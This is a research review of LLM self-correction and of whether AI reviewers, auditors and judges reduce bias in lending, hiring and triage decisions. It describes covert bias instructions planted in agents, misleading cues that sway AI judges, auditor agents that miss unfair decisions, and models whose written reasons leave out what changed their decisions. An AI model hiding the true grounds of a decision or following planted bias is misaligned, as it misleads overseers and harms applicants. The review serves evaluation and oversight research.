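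These scores probably overstate how well self-correction works. The instruction names a fault to avoid, so part of the gain may come from a clearer request, as it did in the word-list task, rather than from reviewing the answer. Because "unknown" is always the right answer here, a model that had only become reluctant to answer would score perfectly. A loan ranking has no "unknown" option, since the model must place every firm somewhere on the list.

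The researchers also tested whether the model could identify what it was correcting. They asked it to name the group that a question stereotyped, and on four of six kinds of bias it did worse after self-correction than without it. They then showed it pairs of its own responses and asked which was less toxic. It answered correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity. The model was improving its output but could not reliably recognise the improvement.

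In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose that repeated instructions activate moral concepts inside the model and make it less uncertain, until its performance settles after several rounds. A model could become more careful in this way without finding a particular error.

Comments from a second model, DeepSeek's chat model, also helped, but they helped less when Mistral wrote out its own reasoning too. In a test on toxic text, the comments alone cut the average toxicity score from 0.053 to 0.022, while comments and written reasoning together cut it to 0.029. Liu, Qi and colleagues found that Mistral's reasoning contributed more to the desired response than the comments did, even though the comments activated the correct justification inside the model more strongly. On the age questions, adding the comments weakened that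 justification in the reasoning Mistral wrote next. All three models in the study are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though one of them was distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and showed clear conflicts of the same kind.

### Training a model to correct itself

By 2024 it was fairly clear that better prompts would not enable models to correct their own reasoning, and some researchers turned to training. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers.

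Their first attempts failed. When they fine-tuned the model on examples of successful corrections, it either kept changing right answers to wrong ones or almost stopped changing its answers, depending on the examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, also led the model to make almost no changes. A model can get the reward by revising well or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Both strategies work equally well on the training problems, but repeating is easier to learn.

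The method that worked, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, training rewards a right second answer while holding the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model has to earn its reward by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second,

α·(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. A repair earns the bonus, damage costs the same amount, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra.

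After training, the model scored 60.0% on its first answers and 64.4% on its second. Nearly all of the improvement in revising came from making fewer correct answers wrong, which fell from 15.8% of all problems to 1.4%. The share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Such corrections were more common on a programming test, where revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. With 32 answers per problem, the trained model gained 10.5 points from voting when half of the answers were revisions, compared with 7.4 points from voting alone.

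SCoRe needs an answer key during training because the reward depends on whether each answer is right. Math and programming problems can have answer keys, but the bank's loan ranking does not, so it is hard to see how the bank would train a model this way to correct its own bias.

### What reasoning models do when they check

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they routinely check earlier steps as they go. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight of these models did after they first reached an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the further checks left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The checking took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

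They also fine-tuned two ordinary models on worked solutions with different amounts of checking. Training on solutions with more checks improved the models by about 4 points, but almost all of the gain was in their first answers rather than in their ability to correct themselves. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same for checks of intermediate steps, 85% to 95% of which confirmed the earlier result. Skipping checks judged unnecessary from past experience reduced token use by up to 20% and left accuracy about the same.

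Confirming a right answer is part of a check's purpose, so these percentages don't show that checking is useless. On balance it helps a little, whereas in 2023 a second look mostly made answers worse. A reasoning model has usually checked its answer several times before any separate review begins, so the remaining errors are ones its own checks did not catch.

### How the 2023 findings look in 2026

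In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) repeated the older kind of test on 29 open models, including some reasoning models. A second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a text, in 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and in 9 of 26 on questions about whether a correlation supports a causal claim. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which got 92% of the mathematics right at first, corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct ones to wrong ones.

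Some of the gains in the study look too good. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to 43% in mathematics, but a model from the same family solved 84% of the arithmetic problems in Reitich's experiment, so something other than reasoning, perhaps a short output limit or an unexpected answer format, probably spoiled many of the first answers. I would put more weight on the reading questions, where the first scores are plausible. On those questions, Zhang also tested five versions of the instruction on 11 models, ranging from urging them to keep their answer to urging them to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and the versions that pushed harder for a change added more errors than corrections, much as the harsher challenges did in the experiment by Laban and colleagues.

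The best evidence for self-correction is in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested tasks where the researchers expected it to work. One was satisfiability, in which the model must find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Finding these values is hard, but checking a proposed set only requires reading through the formula. Averaged over five models, self-review removed about two-thirds of the errors on this task, and it never changed correct answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

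Self-correction worked less well when answers were harder to check. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. Stav and colleagues also had two AI judges rate the subtasks of a reasoning test by how easily a model could verify an answer. Subtasks with answers rated easier to verify tended to show larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65). Those that the judges rated low on both verifiability and reasoning, such as recommending a film, showed little gain or a loss.

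Models can now correct their own reasoning in some cases, so Huang and colleagues were right to include "Yet" in their title. Their explanation, that models correct themselves where they can judge their answers, has held up better than the claim that they cannot do so at all. Their objection about the extra computation also stands, because Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with a vote among several answers. Checking a single ranking for unequal treatment, with no second ranking to compare it with, is more like recommending a film than checking a formula.

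### Does it matter who wrote the draft?

A model may overlook errors in its own writing that it would catch in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply, and compared how often the model then reached the right answer. If it succeeds 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, its "blind spot" is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

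The blind spot seems to come more from habit than from lack of knowledge, since adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank it by 89%. Tsui found that ordinary training examples rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while examples written by reasoning models contain many such corrections.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) recommends having the same model review its answer in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it, partly because of Tsui's finding. But that finding came from planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. A new conversation may therefore help a little, but most of the errors would probably go uncaught. The experiment also included no flawless answers, so it can't show how many false alarms a new conversation would add.

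Even when someone else finds the error, a model might resist a correction to its own text. In June 2026, Guey and Bougault tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing everything in capitals. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with one edit that the program had confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation, and a model from a different family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

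The author models rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the author models were not detectably more likely to reject good edits and may have been slightly less likely to. An earlier round with 27 drafts showed no difference.

Guey and Bougault acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Models rejected between 14% and 18% of corrections to their own drafts, while outside models rejected between 9% and 44%, so the size and direction of the gap depended largely on which outside model judged which draft. The four models were also mid-range, because stronger models break too few of these instructions to test. And an edit that removes a comma gives a model little reason to defend its draft, compared with one that overturns a judgement. Still, the test makes it less likely that self-review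 fails because models defend their own drafts. The models were given finished corrections and accepted most of them, whereas in ordinary self-review a model has to find the fault and write the correction itself.

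## Does a reviewer make decisions about people fairer?

In the most direct test so far, separate auditors raised far more flags than a model auditing itself, but the outcomes stayed about as unequal. Arslan simulated a hospital in a disaster, where patients arrive over time and compete for a few beds. The patients in each matched pair differ only in nationality, religion, body type or a proxy, such as phone brand.

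GPT-4o-mini filled every role. In one condition, a single call assessed the patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision. The other condition used nine agents, each a separate call to the model with its own role. Four assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited the allocations. Both conditions handled the same 1,152 pairs. Twins received different outcomes in 79 pairs (6.9%) with the single agent and in 70 (6.1%) with the nine. The difference of 0.8 percentage points isn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +2.8), but the interval also includes a fairly large improvement.

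The auditors checked each decision against five policies. Four banned discrimination, invented facts, giving out beds outside the procedure, and sharing demographic details needlessly. The fifth required a complete record. The single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy.

Arslan does not say whether a flag could reverse a decision. Apparently flags usually did not, because 49 of the 70 unequal pairs had a flag somewhere in their record and still ended unequal. If the auditors could not change who got a bed, there is no reason to expect them to make the outcomes fairer, and the experiment tests only whether they notice unfairness.

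Even on that question, the result is hard to interpret, because Arslan does not report how often the auditors flagged twins who were treated equally, or which policy produced which flag rate. If the auditors flagged 62% of decisions for discrimination, and a flag on either twin counted as a catch, flagging at random at the same rate would catch 1 − 0.38², or 86%, of the unequal pairs. At a flag rate of 7%, it would catch only 14%.

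### What happens when the auditor is overloaded

Arslan also let the auditors review every decision in half of the episodes and only one per time step in the other half. A follow-up experiment kept the limit of one per time step but put decisions first in the queue if they ended in denial or if their written reasons mentioned a protected attribute.

Arslan reports percentages, and the counts below are the ones that fit them.

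| | Enough capacity | Overloaded, first come first served | Overloaded, risky cases first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal pairs | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Reviewed (coverage) | 38 (100%) | 21 (65.6%) | 22 (91.7%) |
| Caught | 31 (81.6%) | 18 (56.2%) | 19 (79.2%) |
| Caught, as a share of those reviewed | 82% | 86% | 86% |

The overloaded auditors missed more because they reviewed fewer cases. Their judgement on the cases they did review showed no clear decline, although there were too few pairs to rule out a moderate one. Changing the order restored most of the coverage without adding capacity. The rise in coverage is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but the rise in catches is not (*p* = 0.092).

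The new order probably works so well because of how the experiment defines bias. If one twin gets a bed and the other doesn't, one decision is a denial, so a queue that starts with denials will tend to reach every such pair. A bank could copy this by reviewing declined loans first, but that would miss applicants approved on worse terms.

The follow-up used the same patients and changed only the audit queue, yet the number of unequal pairs apparently fell from 32 to 24. If flags could not change decisions, that drop is run-to-run variation. Some of the unequal outcomes in the main experiment may therefore also come from inconsistency rather than a response to nationality or religion, in which case an auditor would find no discrimination in them.

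### Why one file rarely shows discrimination

A reviewer can catch some unfair decisions by reading a single file. If the policy requires a debt coverage ratio of 1.2 and the primary model declines a firm with 1.4, the reviewer can see the error in the file. Most unequal treatment is harder to catch because it affects borderline cases, where either decision can be defended.

In a hypothetical example, a primary model reviews 100 pairs of loan applications, identical except that one applicant has a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The model approves both applications in 58 pairs and declines both in 30. It declines only the Black-named applicant in 9 pairs and only the White-named applicant in 3. In total, it declines 39 Black-named and 33 White-named applicants, a gap of 6 percentage points.

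Suppose a reviewer then sees the 39 declined files with Black-named owners, one at a time. Thirty of them would have failed under either name, and nine failed because of the name or by chance. All 39 probably have some real weakness, such as thin cash reserves or a short trading history, which will appear in the primary model's reasons. To find the nine, the reviewer would need to know the decision on an identical file with the other name, and such a file exists only in an experiment.

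The reviewer could instead even out the totals by approving six of the 39. If it chose them at random, only one or two would come from the nine. The decline rates would then match at 33%, but seven or eight Black-named applicants would still fare worse than their twins, and four or five others would fare better than theirs.

Even someone with all 200 decisions would struggle to prove discrimination. By McNemar's test, chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. If the files were not paired, as in a bank's real records, a gap of 39% against 33% would be even weaker evidence. With 1,000 pairs and a split of 90 to 30, chance would be an implausible explanation. Fairness audits therefore use large samples. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a kind of audit in which a regulator submits many queries and compares how often each group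 gets a positive decision. The queries must also resemble the people the system serves, or the audit will not measure the gap between groups among those people.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) make the same argument in *Disparity Laundering* about teams of agents in which no member sees more than one version of a case. They tested teams of five agents on 120 real emergency cases, changing only the patient's stated race. In one case, three of the five agents first rated the Black version one level more urgent than the White version, while the other two rated both the same. After one round of discussion, those two joined the majority. Each version then had a unanimous, defensible rating, and the only disagreement that pointed towards equal treatment had disappeared.

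### What the written reasons leave out

A reviewer could learn more from a single file if the primary model wrote down what influenced it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for influences that models don't mention. A language model proposed attributes that might matter in hiring, lending or university admissions. The researchers produced two versions of each application, one with the attribute strengthened and one with it weakened or removed, and compared seven models' decisions on the two versions. They kept an attribute if it shifted decisions significantly and the models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

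Claude Sonnet 4 declined one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, first as an insurmountable problem and then as a weakness that good credit outweighed, so a reviewer who read either explanation alone would have had little reason to object. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

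Most of the unmentioned effects were between 2 and 6 points. Those involving gender favoured women, and those involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The search was designed to find unmentioned influences, so it doesn't show that models usually leave influences unmentioned. It discarded many attributes because the models did cite them.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its hiring decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. None of the explanations acknowledged either attribute. Wang and colleagues later found the same in emergency triage. In a rerun with written reasons, the two versions of a patient received different urgency ratings in 62 of 720 comparisons, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those ratings mentioned race.

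Grok 4.1 Fast is an exception. For one attribute related to race, 67.5% of its ordinary answers mentioned the subject, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But Grok's answers often mentioned it only to dismiss it, as in loan cases where they described an applicant's background as irrelevant to the credit decision. Whether an answer mentions an attribute is therefore a poor guide to whether the attribute affected the decision. A queue like Arslan's, which moves files that name a protected attribute to the front, could fill up with Grok's disclaimers and delay the review of GPT-4.1's unexplained differences.

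### Telling the model to be fair

The cheapest alternative to adding a reviewer is to instruct the first model not to discriminate, and a reviewer depends on instructions too. Such instructions work well in simple experiments. When Karvonen and Marks gave models one of four warnings against discrimination along with résumés whose names signalled race and gender, the measured bias nearly disappeared.

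They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by asking for only the top 10% of candidates. The warnings stayed in place, but interview rates now favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Asking the larger commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to be highly selective.

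The researchers tested whether the gap came from the company description, which was taken from Meta's careers page and praised diversity. The gap remained after they deleted those phrases. When they replaced the candidates' names with a mention of a college alumni group, models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges, so hiding names would not have solved the problem.

Instructions have made bias worse in other models. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found that Gemma favoured White and Asian job applicants over Black and Latino ones. A simple request for fairness increased its bias score by 137%, and a reminder that discrimination is illegal increased it by 141%. Several stronger warnings made Gemma reject every applicant, which treated the groups equally but made its decisions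 useless.

Because these results go in opposite directions, a reviewer set up to correct for minority applicants being ranked too low could reduce Gemma's bias but would increase the bias that Karvonen and Marks found. The right correction depends on the direction of the primary model's bias, which a single file does not show.

In the triage experiment, Wang and colleagues tried three late corrections across five models and four ways of arranging the discussion. All 20 combinations rated Black patients as more urgent on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 levels on a five-level scale. Telling the final step to be fair did not consistently reduce the gap, and neither did removing all words about race from its input. By then, the earlier agents had turned the difference into ordinary urgency scores. A bank that anonymises a loan file for the reviewer but includes the primary model's score would have the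 same problem.

The third correction resembles self-review. Wang and colleagues told every agent to recognise and correct its own bias before contributing, and the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations.

More specific instructions have worked better. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring committees and compared matched candidates at each stage, including the agents' private assessments and their requests for further checks. They found that agents repeatedly treated career gaps as suspicious, used signals such as university rank as evidence of ability, and requested checks unevenly across identity groups.

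The researchers then wrote an instruction for each problem and compared the set with a generic reminder. On their own composite measure of unfairness, the reminder raised the score from 8.6 to 10.1, while the targeted instructions lowered it to 2.4, a reduction of 72%. The share of candidates hired barely changed, from 92.5% to 90.7%. The instructions worked least well against signals such as university rank. The comparison suggests that a model can act on instructions about specific problems when a general reminder fails. The researchers identified those problems by comparing thousands of matched cases, which an ordinary reviewer does not do.

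Developers who can alter the primary model's internals have another option. Karvonen and Marks estimated a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) that separates, for example, Black-named from White-named applicants. If *u* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along it, they replaced each activation *v* with

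*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)·*u*.

This moves every applicant to the same point along the direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, including the one with college affiliations. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a bank that rents a commercial model could not use it.

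### Can other agents correct a biased one?

In *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* (Hassan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the diagnostic accuracy of a doctor agent instructed to distrust certain patients fell by up to 24 percentage points, even though it could consult a specialist agent without that instruction. Each condition had only 25 cases, so that drop amounts to six diagnoses. The study also had no version without the specialist, so it can't show whether consulting the specialist helped.

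A developer also cannot predict a team's bias by testing its members separately. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) measured bias as the difference in accuracy between demographic groups on income and credit data. In one team, each of three models had a difference of at most 0.115 when tested alone, but the team's difference was above 0.13. The increase is modest, but it means a system could exceed a bias limit that each of its models meets.

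Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted the bias themselves. Their agents predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, and some received a covert instruction to favour one gender in borderline cases. The study measures how far this instruction shifts the predictions:

shift = (*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*r*₂ − *b*₂).

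Here *b*₁ and *r*₁ are the predicted failure rates of the favoured group before and after the instruction, and *b*₂ and *r*₂ are the same rates for the other group. If the favoured group's rate falls from 30% to 20% and the other group's rises from 30% to 35%, the shift is 0.15.

In one version of the team, one agent explained patterns in the data and another made the prediction. Another version added a judge agent and a statistical model calibrated so that its probabilities match actual pass rates. The system used the statistical model's probability when that model and the predicting agent agreed on pass or fail, and the judge decided when they disagreed. The table gives the shifts for the mathematics course under instructions to favour female students.

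| Model | No statistical model, predictor biased | Statistical model added, predictor biased | Statistical model added, sum of the three agents' separate shifts | Statistical model added, all three agents biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.476 | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
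| Qwen3.6+ | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The statistical model reduced the average shift by 74% when only the predicting agent was biased, but much of the shift returned when every agent was biased, including the judge. For Gemini 3, the combined shift was nearly twice the sum of the agents' separate effects. For three of the other four models, it was smaller than the sum. Wu and colleagues describe the agents as amplifying each other beyond the sum, which is clearly true of Gemini 3 and may be true of GPT-5.4.

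The statistical model protected against the instructed bias because it had learned from real results and never read the covert instruction. An LLM judge may be swayed by whatever sways the predicting agent. A bank could build a similar predictor from its repayment records, but the measure counts only the shift that the instruction causes, so it would not include any disparity the predictor had learned from past data.

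Another way to supply the missing comparison is to give each agent a different version of the same patient. Wang and colleagues did this with the five triage agents, describing the patient as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. When every agent read all the others' answers, the gap between the agents with the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94%. The gap grew in three of the five models when each agent read only the previous agent's answer.

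The reduction is less impressive than it looks. It is a smaller gap between agents within one discussion, not between final decisions for different patients, and agents that read each other's ratings tend to converge anyway. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler solution, giving every agent the version with no race stated. This makes the gap zero by design, and it hardly changed accuracy. For a bank, it would mean removing the owner's name before the primary model reads the file, not just before the reviewer does, though proxies such as an address would remain.

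### When there is little bias to remove

A reviewer cannot remove bias that the primary model doesn't have. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests for hiring, lending and medical triage decisions to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-named candidates 0.2 percentage points less often than White-named ones, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

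A gap of 0.2 percentage points would keep two of every 1,000 Black-named candidates off the shortlist. A reviewer that wrongly changed 1% of those 1,000 decisions would change ten. This floor effect, in which the gap starts too small to shrink much further, is a form of the break-even problem that is hard to escape. In deciding review, the reviewer's own biases could also replace a small gap with a larger one.

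*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) also found little effect of names. Across four models and 7,909 decisions, the name had a significant effect in only 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, all in hiring. In those four, the average scores of the six groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and White male names scored lowest. The study's widest gap, 4.5 points, was in another hiring combination, where Black male names scored lowest, but it fell just short of significance. In one condition, the model had to imagine an advocate and a sceptical reviewer debating the case before it decided. Two of the four significant effects occurred in that condition, so the imagined reviewer did not reliably remove the effect of names.

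Poor statistics can also make random variation look like bias for a reviewer to fix. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two repeated runs. The first gap was 2.4 times the second, which they read as substantial bias. But even if the names have no effect, the range of six draws of normally distributed noise is on average 2.25 times the difference between two. Nearly all of the apparent bias therefore came from the method.

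Neither study proves that current models are fair. The two studies are not independent, because Vohra and Ravikiran used base profiles from AgentFairBench. They used only 12 profiles for each type of decision. Their estimates for hiring were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty of the size found in earlier research, but those for lending and triage were not. Names were the only signal of race and gender, and a dialect or a photograph might have a stronger effect.

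The prompts were also short and plain, and Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with prompts like these before they added a company description. A bank that finds no gap with a bare prompt should repeat the test with the prompt it uses in practice before concluding that a reviewer would have nothing to correct.

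## Does a reviewer remove the biases of an AI judge?

Many questions given to LLM judges have a right answer, so bias review is easier to test on them than on a loan ranking. Researchers can insert a misleading cue, add a reviewer and count the correct verdicts. The results depend heavily on the reviewer. In the *Chain-of-Models* experiment, Wang and colleagues found that one reviewer removed two-thirds of the errors under one cue, while another cut accuracy by half under a different cue.

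### A second model with the final say

The primary model was always Qwen2.5-72B, and the five reviewers came from other model families. Three of the four cues favoured a wrong option. One was a claim that 87% of respondents had chosen it, another was a claim that leading professors endorsed it, and the third was the user's own opinion. The fourth cue was an irrelevant passage. Each cue had 200 questions. The reviewer read the same prompt, including the cue, along with the primary model's reasoning and answer, then gave the final answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers after review and, in brackets, the reviewer's score when it worked alone.

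| Reviewer | Claimed majority | Claimed experts | Irrelevant passage | User's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (primary model alone) | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 (81.0) | 82.8 (78.0) | 94.0 (93.5) | 64.0 (59.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 (77.5) | 58.5 (50.5) | 79.0 (93.5) | 69.0 (62.5) |
| GLM-5 | 57.5 (72.5) | 71.5 (59.0) | 93.0 (89.5) | 89.0 (88.5) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 (86.5) | 62.0 (75.5) | 90.5 (95.0) | 82.5 (81.5) |
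| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 (87.5) | 50.0 (82.0) | 80.5 (97.0) | 71.5 (88.0) |

Only seven of the 20 combinations of reviewer and cue beat the primary model alone. With the irrelevant passage, the primary model was already right 95.5% of the time, and all five reviewers lowered its accuracy, which is another example of the break-even problem.

GPT-4o was the best reviewer for three cues but slightly lowered accuracy when the user had stated an opinion. Wang and colleagues therefore tested choosing a different reviewer for each cue, using half of the questions to choose and the other half to measure accuracy. On the second half, the primary model alone got 80.5% right, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o reviewed every cue and 88.4% when the reviewer was chosen by cue. The whole advantage over always using GPT-4o came from the questions with a stated opinion, where GLM-5 replaced it and accuracy rose from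 63% to 87%.

The fixed reviewer's gain of two points may be an underestimate. Across all the questions, GPT-4o raised accuracy from 77.6% to 82.4%, a larger gain because the primary model happened to do worse on the half used for choosing. The study gives no confidence intervals, and an estimate of two to five points seems fair.

Choosing by cue also requires knowing which cue a prompt contains, and Wang and colleagues assume that the developer knows this. They describe a detector that finds every cue in their test, but it searches for words from their own templates, such as "majority" or "professor", so it could easily miss a reworded cue.

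### Why a model that resists a cue can be a poor reviewer

Kimi-K2.5 resisted the claimed majority better than any other model when it worked alone, getting 87.5% right, but it was the worst reviewer under the same cue, with 40%. It would have scored 83% by approving everything, and about 87.5% by ignoring the primary model's work and answering for itself.

If Kimi had only missed errors, accuracy would have stayed at 83%. For it to fall to 40%, Kimi must have overturned at least 52% of the correct answers it reviewed, and more if it also fixed any wrong ones. Testing Kimi on its own can't predict this drop, because it doesn't measure how often Kimi overturns correct answers or fixes wrong ones.

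A model answering alone has to work out the answer and ignore one misleading sentence. As a reviewer, it also has to read another model's complete argument and decide whether to trust it. If the misleading sentence swayed the primary model, that argument supports the same wrong option, so the reviewer has two influences to resist. If the primary model was right, the reviewer has to recognise that the argument is sound and leave the answer alone.

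Text that only resembles reasoning can sway a judge too. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers. DeepSeek models then leaned towards the later answer, although the phrase contains no information about either one. A reviewer in *Chain-of-Models* reads a full page of such deliberation before it decides.

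A flaw in the set-up may account for part of Kimi's sharp drop as a reviewer. The reviewer instruction that Wang and colleagues print asks which response is better and requests "A or B", but the factual questions have more than two options. A model that followed it literally would get most of them wrong. In a separate test, judges choose between two responses, so "A or B" fits, and the user states an opinion. Kimi scored 42.5% alone on that test and 52.5% as a reviewer, almost level with GPT-4o's 53%. On the factual questions with the same cue, Kimi scored 16.5 points lower as a reviewer than alone. The gap between resisting a bias and reviewing for it is probably real, since other models show it too, but Kimi's 40% may exaggerate it.

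### Choosing a reviewer by trial

Wang and colleagues turn their findings into a scoring rule. For each candidate reviewer and each cue, they calculate

score = 0.2·*d* + 0.3·*r* + 0.5·*e*.

In this formula, *d* is how differently the candidate and the primary model respond to a set of test prompts, *r* is the candidate's accuracy when it faces the cue alone, and *e* is its accuracy as a reviewer in a trial. For the claimed experts, GPT-4o scores 0.2 × 0.065 + 0.3 × 0.780 + 0.5 × 0.825 = 0.66. Kimi differs more from the primary model and resists the cue better, but its poor trial result lowers its score to 0.53.

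Without *e*, the rule picks Kimi for all four cues, and accuracy falls to 66%, compared with 80.5% without review. With *e* alone, the rule makes the same choice as with all three terms, at least for the claimed experts. So in practice, the rule amounts to trying each reviewer on a sample and keeping the best. The results also give little support to the idea that a more different model makes a better reviewer. Kimi was the most different from the other models, while GPT-4o was about as similar to the primary model as models in the same family are to each other.

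The rule leaves out the option of replacing the primary model. Kimi working alone got 88.6% right on average over the four cues, as good as the best-chosen reviewers. Using it alone takes one call instead of two, and the developer doesn't need to know the cue. Wang and colleagues assume that the developer must keep the primary model for other reasons, such as cost or a contract. A developer who is free to replace it would gain nothing from the review.

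Adding more reviewers did not help either. When six models reviewed one another in sequence under the claimed majority, accuracy was 39%, 61.5% or 83.5%, depending on their order. The lowest score came from the order that ended with Kimi, and the highest from the order that ended with Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 83% alone. The last model seems to have determined most of the result.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reviewer has to be a different model, but they never had Qwen2.5-72B review its own answers. In the closest condition, it reviewed answers from a smaller model in the same family, which doesn't test whether a model can review its own.

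### A judge that reviews its own verdict

Yin, Wu and colleagues at the American bank Capital One ran the missing test on newer models in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). They used Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B as judges and tested seven biases, with 500 questions for each. The judge first chose an answer without explaining it. The same model then received a description of one bias and reasoned step by step about whether the choice showed it. Finally, the judge read this analysis and chose again. The review was advisory, because the judge could keep its first choice.

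The study compares self-review with two alternatives. The first warns the judge about the bias before it chooses, with no review afterwards. The second keeps the review procedure but takes the analysis from RBD-8B, a small model that other researchers fine-tuned to detect bias in judges. The table averages the three judges' scores. For order bias, the score is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the answers swap places. For the other biases, it is the share of correct verdicts.

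| | Claimed authority | Length | Formatting | Order | All seven biases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard instruction | 67.0 | 88.5 | 94.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| Warning beforehand | 82.7 | 88.3 | 94.1 | 85.3 | 89.6 |
| Review by the outside critic | 73.5 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 72.9 | 86.7 |
| Self-review | 77.5 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 85.9 | 90.8 |

Self-review raised the score in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's score on order, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Three of the gains were under one percentage point, which is roughly how much repeated runs of the same condition vary, but most were clearly larger. The largest was Gemma's gain on length, from 76.4% to 91.6%.

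The trained critic improved all nine results on three of the four biases in its training data. On biases outside its training data, it made five of nine results worse, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that a trained detector doesn't generalise reliably. That may be right, but the critic's worst failures were on order, the fourth bias in its training data. It lowered consistency for all three judges, and Gemma's fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. A small critic may give poor advice to a stronger judge whether or not the bias was in its training data.

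### A warning before or a review after

Warning and self-review differed most clearly in the test of claimed authority, where the researchers had a model add invented citations to wrong answers and rewrite the right ones in a casual tone. Claude got 106 of the 500 questions wrong under the standard instruction. A warning beforehand fixed 62 of those errors, and self-review fixed 28. The overall accuracy figures imply that the warning also caused about three new errors and self-review caused none.

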